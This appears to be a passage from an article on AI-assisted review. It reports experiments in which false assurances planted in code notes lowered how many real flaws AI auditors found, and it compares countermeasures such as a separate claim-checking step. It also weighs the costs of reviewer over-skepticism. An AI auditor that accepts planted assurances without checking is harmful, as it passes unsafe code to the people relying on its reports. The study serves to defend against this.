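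False assurances lowered the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms did no significant harm, and sometimes helped, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80 percent of false alarms but only 28 percent of false assurances. When the experimenters asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so it could usually recognize a false assurance but often didn't check.

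In the experiment's version of commit-first review, the model audited the code without the notes, then reconsidered with them. This made true notes more useful but raised accuracy against false assurances by only about five points. Instructions to be skeptical were also unreliable. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain was much smaller in a repeat on new code and could have been due to chance.

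Moving the check into a separate step worked better. One call to the model compared every note with the code, and the audit then received a list of the notes that the code contradicted. In a test with hypotheses fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. A second model gained half as much, and that gain could have been due to chance.

These results come from AI models, so they are only suggestive about people. But even if people behave differently, a human reviewer who relies on an AI auditor's report inherits its mistakes. A report that something is safe deserves at least as much checking as a report that something is wrong. Reviewers usually check it less, because it doesn't point them to a specific problem and gives them a reason to stop looking.

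### When skepticism leads experts to reject good work

A procedure that makes experts resist the AI may also make them reject its correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, agreeing with the AI less often is not an improvement in itself.

Three of the experiments allow a rough comparison. The share of correct advice that people followed in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment has to be calculated from their averages, and the figures combine all three slower designs. Fogliato and colleagues' figures cover the findings on which radiologists were expected to agree most.

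| Experiment | Wrong advice followed, without → with procedure | Right advice followed, without → with procedure | Approval gap, without → with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, laypeople | 64% → 48% | 72% → 67% | 0.08 → 0.19 |
| Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists | 38% → 34% | 96% → 94% | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, students | 65% → 41% | 81% → 86% | 0.16 → 0.45 |

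The objection applies best to the experts. The veterinary radiologists followed both kinds of advice slightly less often, and their ability to tell one from the other barely changed. They were already much better at this than the other two groups, so the procedure had less room to help. But with only 19 radiologists, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Whether extra skepticism is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right. Ordinary review takes five minutes per output, and a stricter procedure takes eight.

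| | Accept everything | Ordinary review | Stricter procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved, of 100 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 900 | 0 | 27 | 72 |
| Correct verdicts, of 1,000 | 900 | 913 | 898 |
| Reviewers' time | None | 83 hours | 133 hours |

The stricter procedure produces the fewest correct verdicts of the three, slightly fewer than using no reviewers. It also catches 30 more errors than ordinary review, but adds 45 needless rejections and 50 hours of work. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the errors are security holes in a bank's software, but not if they are clumsy sentences in an internal memo. Readers can see this tradeoff only if a test reports both accuracy and overreliance.

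A fair test of any of these procedures would report how many wrong outputs reviewers approve, how many right outputs they reject, and how long they take, and would compare these results with simply accepting the AI's answer. It would recruit the kind of experts who will do the real work and randomly assign them either to use the procedure or to have the same extra time without it. The answer key should come from people who had not seen the AI's output, or from later results. The AI's error rate should be realistic, since frequent mistakes make reviewers wary.

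That last condition requires a lot of reviewing. If the AI is wrong 2 percent of the time, reviewers have to read about 5,000 outputs to encounter 100 errors. The test would also have to run for months, since reviewers who write careful reasons in the first week may paste the same sentence into every box by the tenth.
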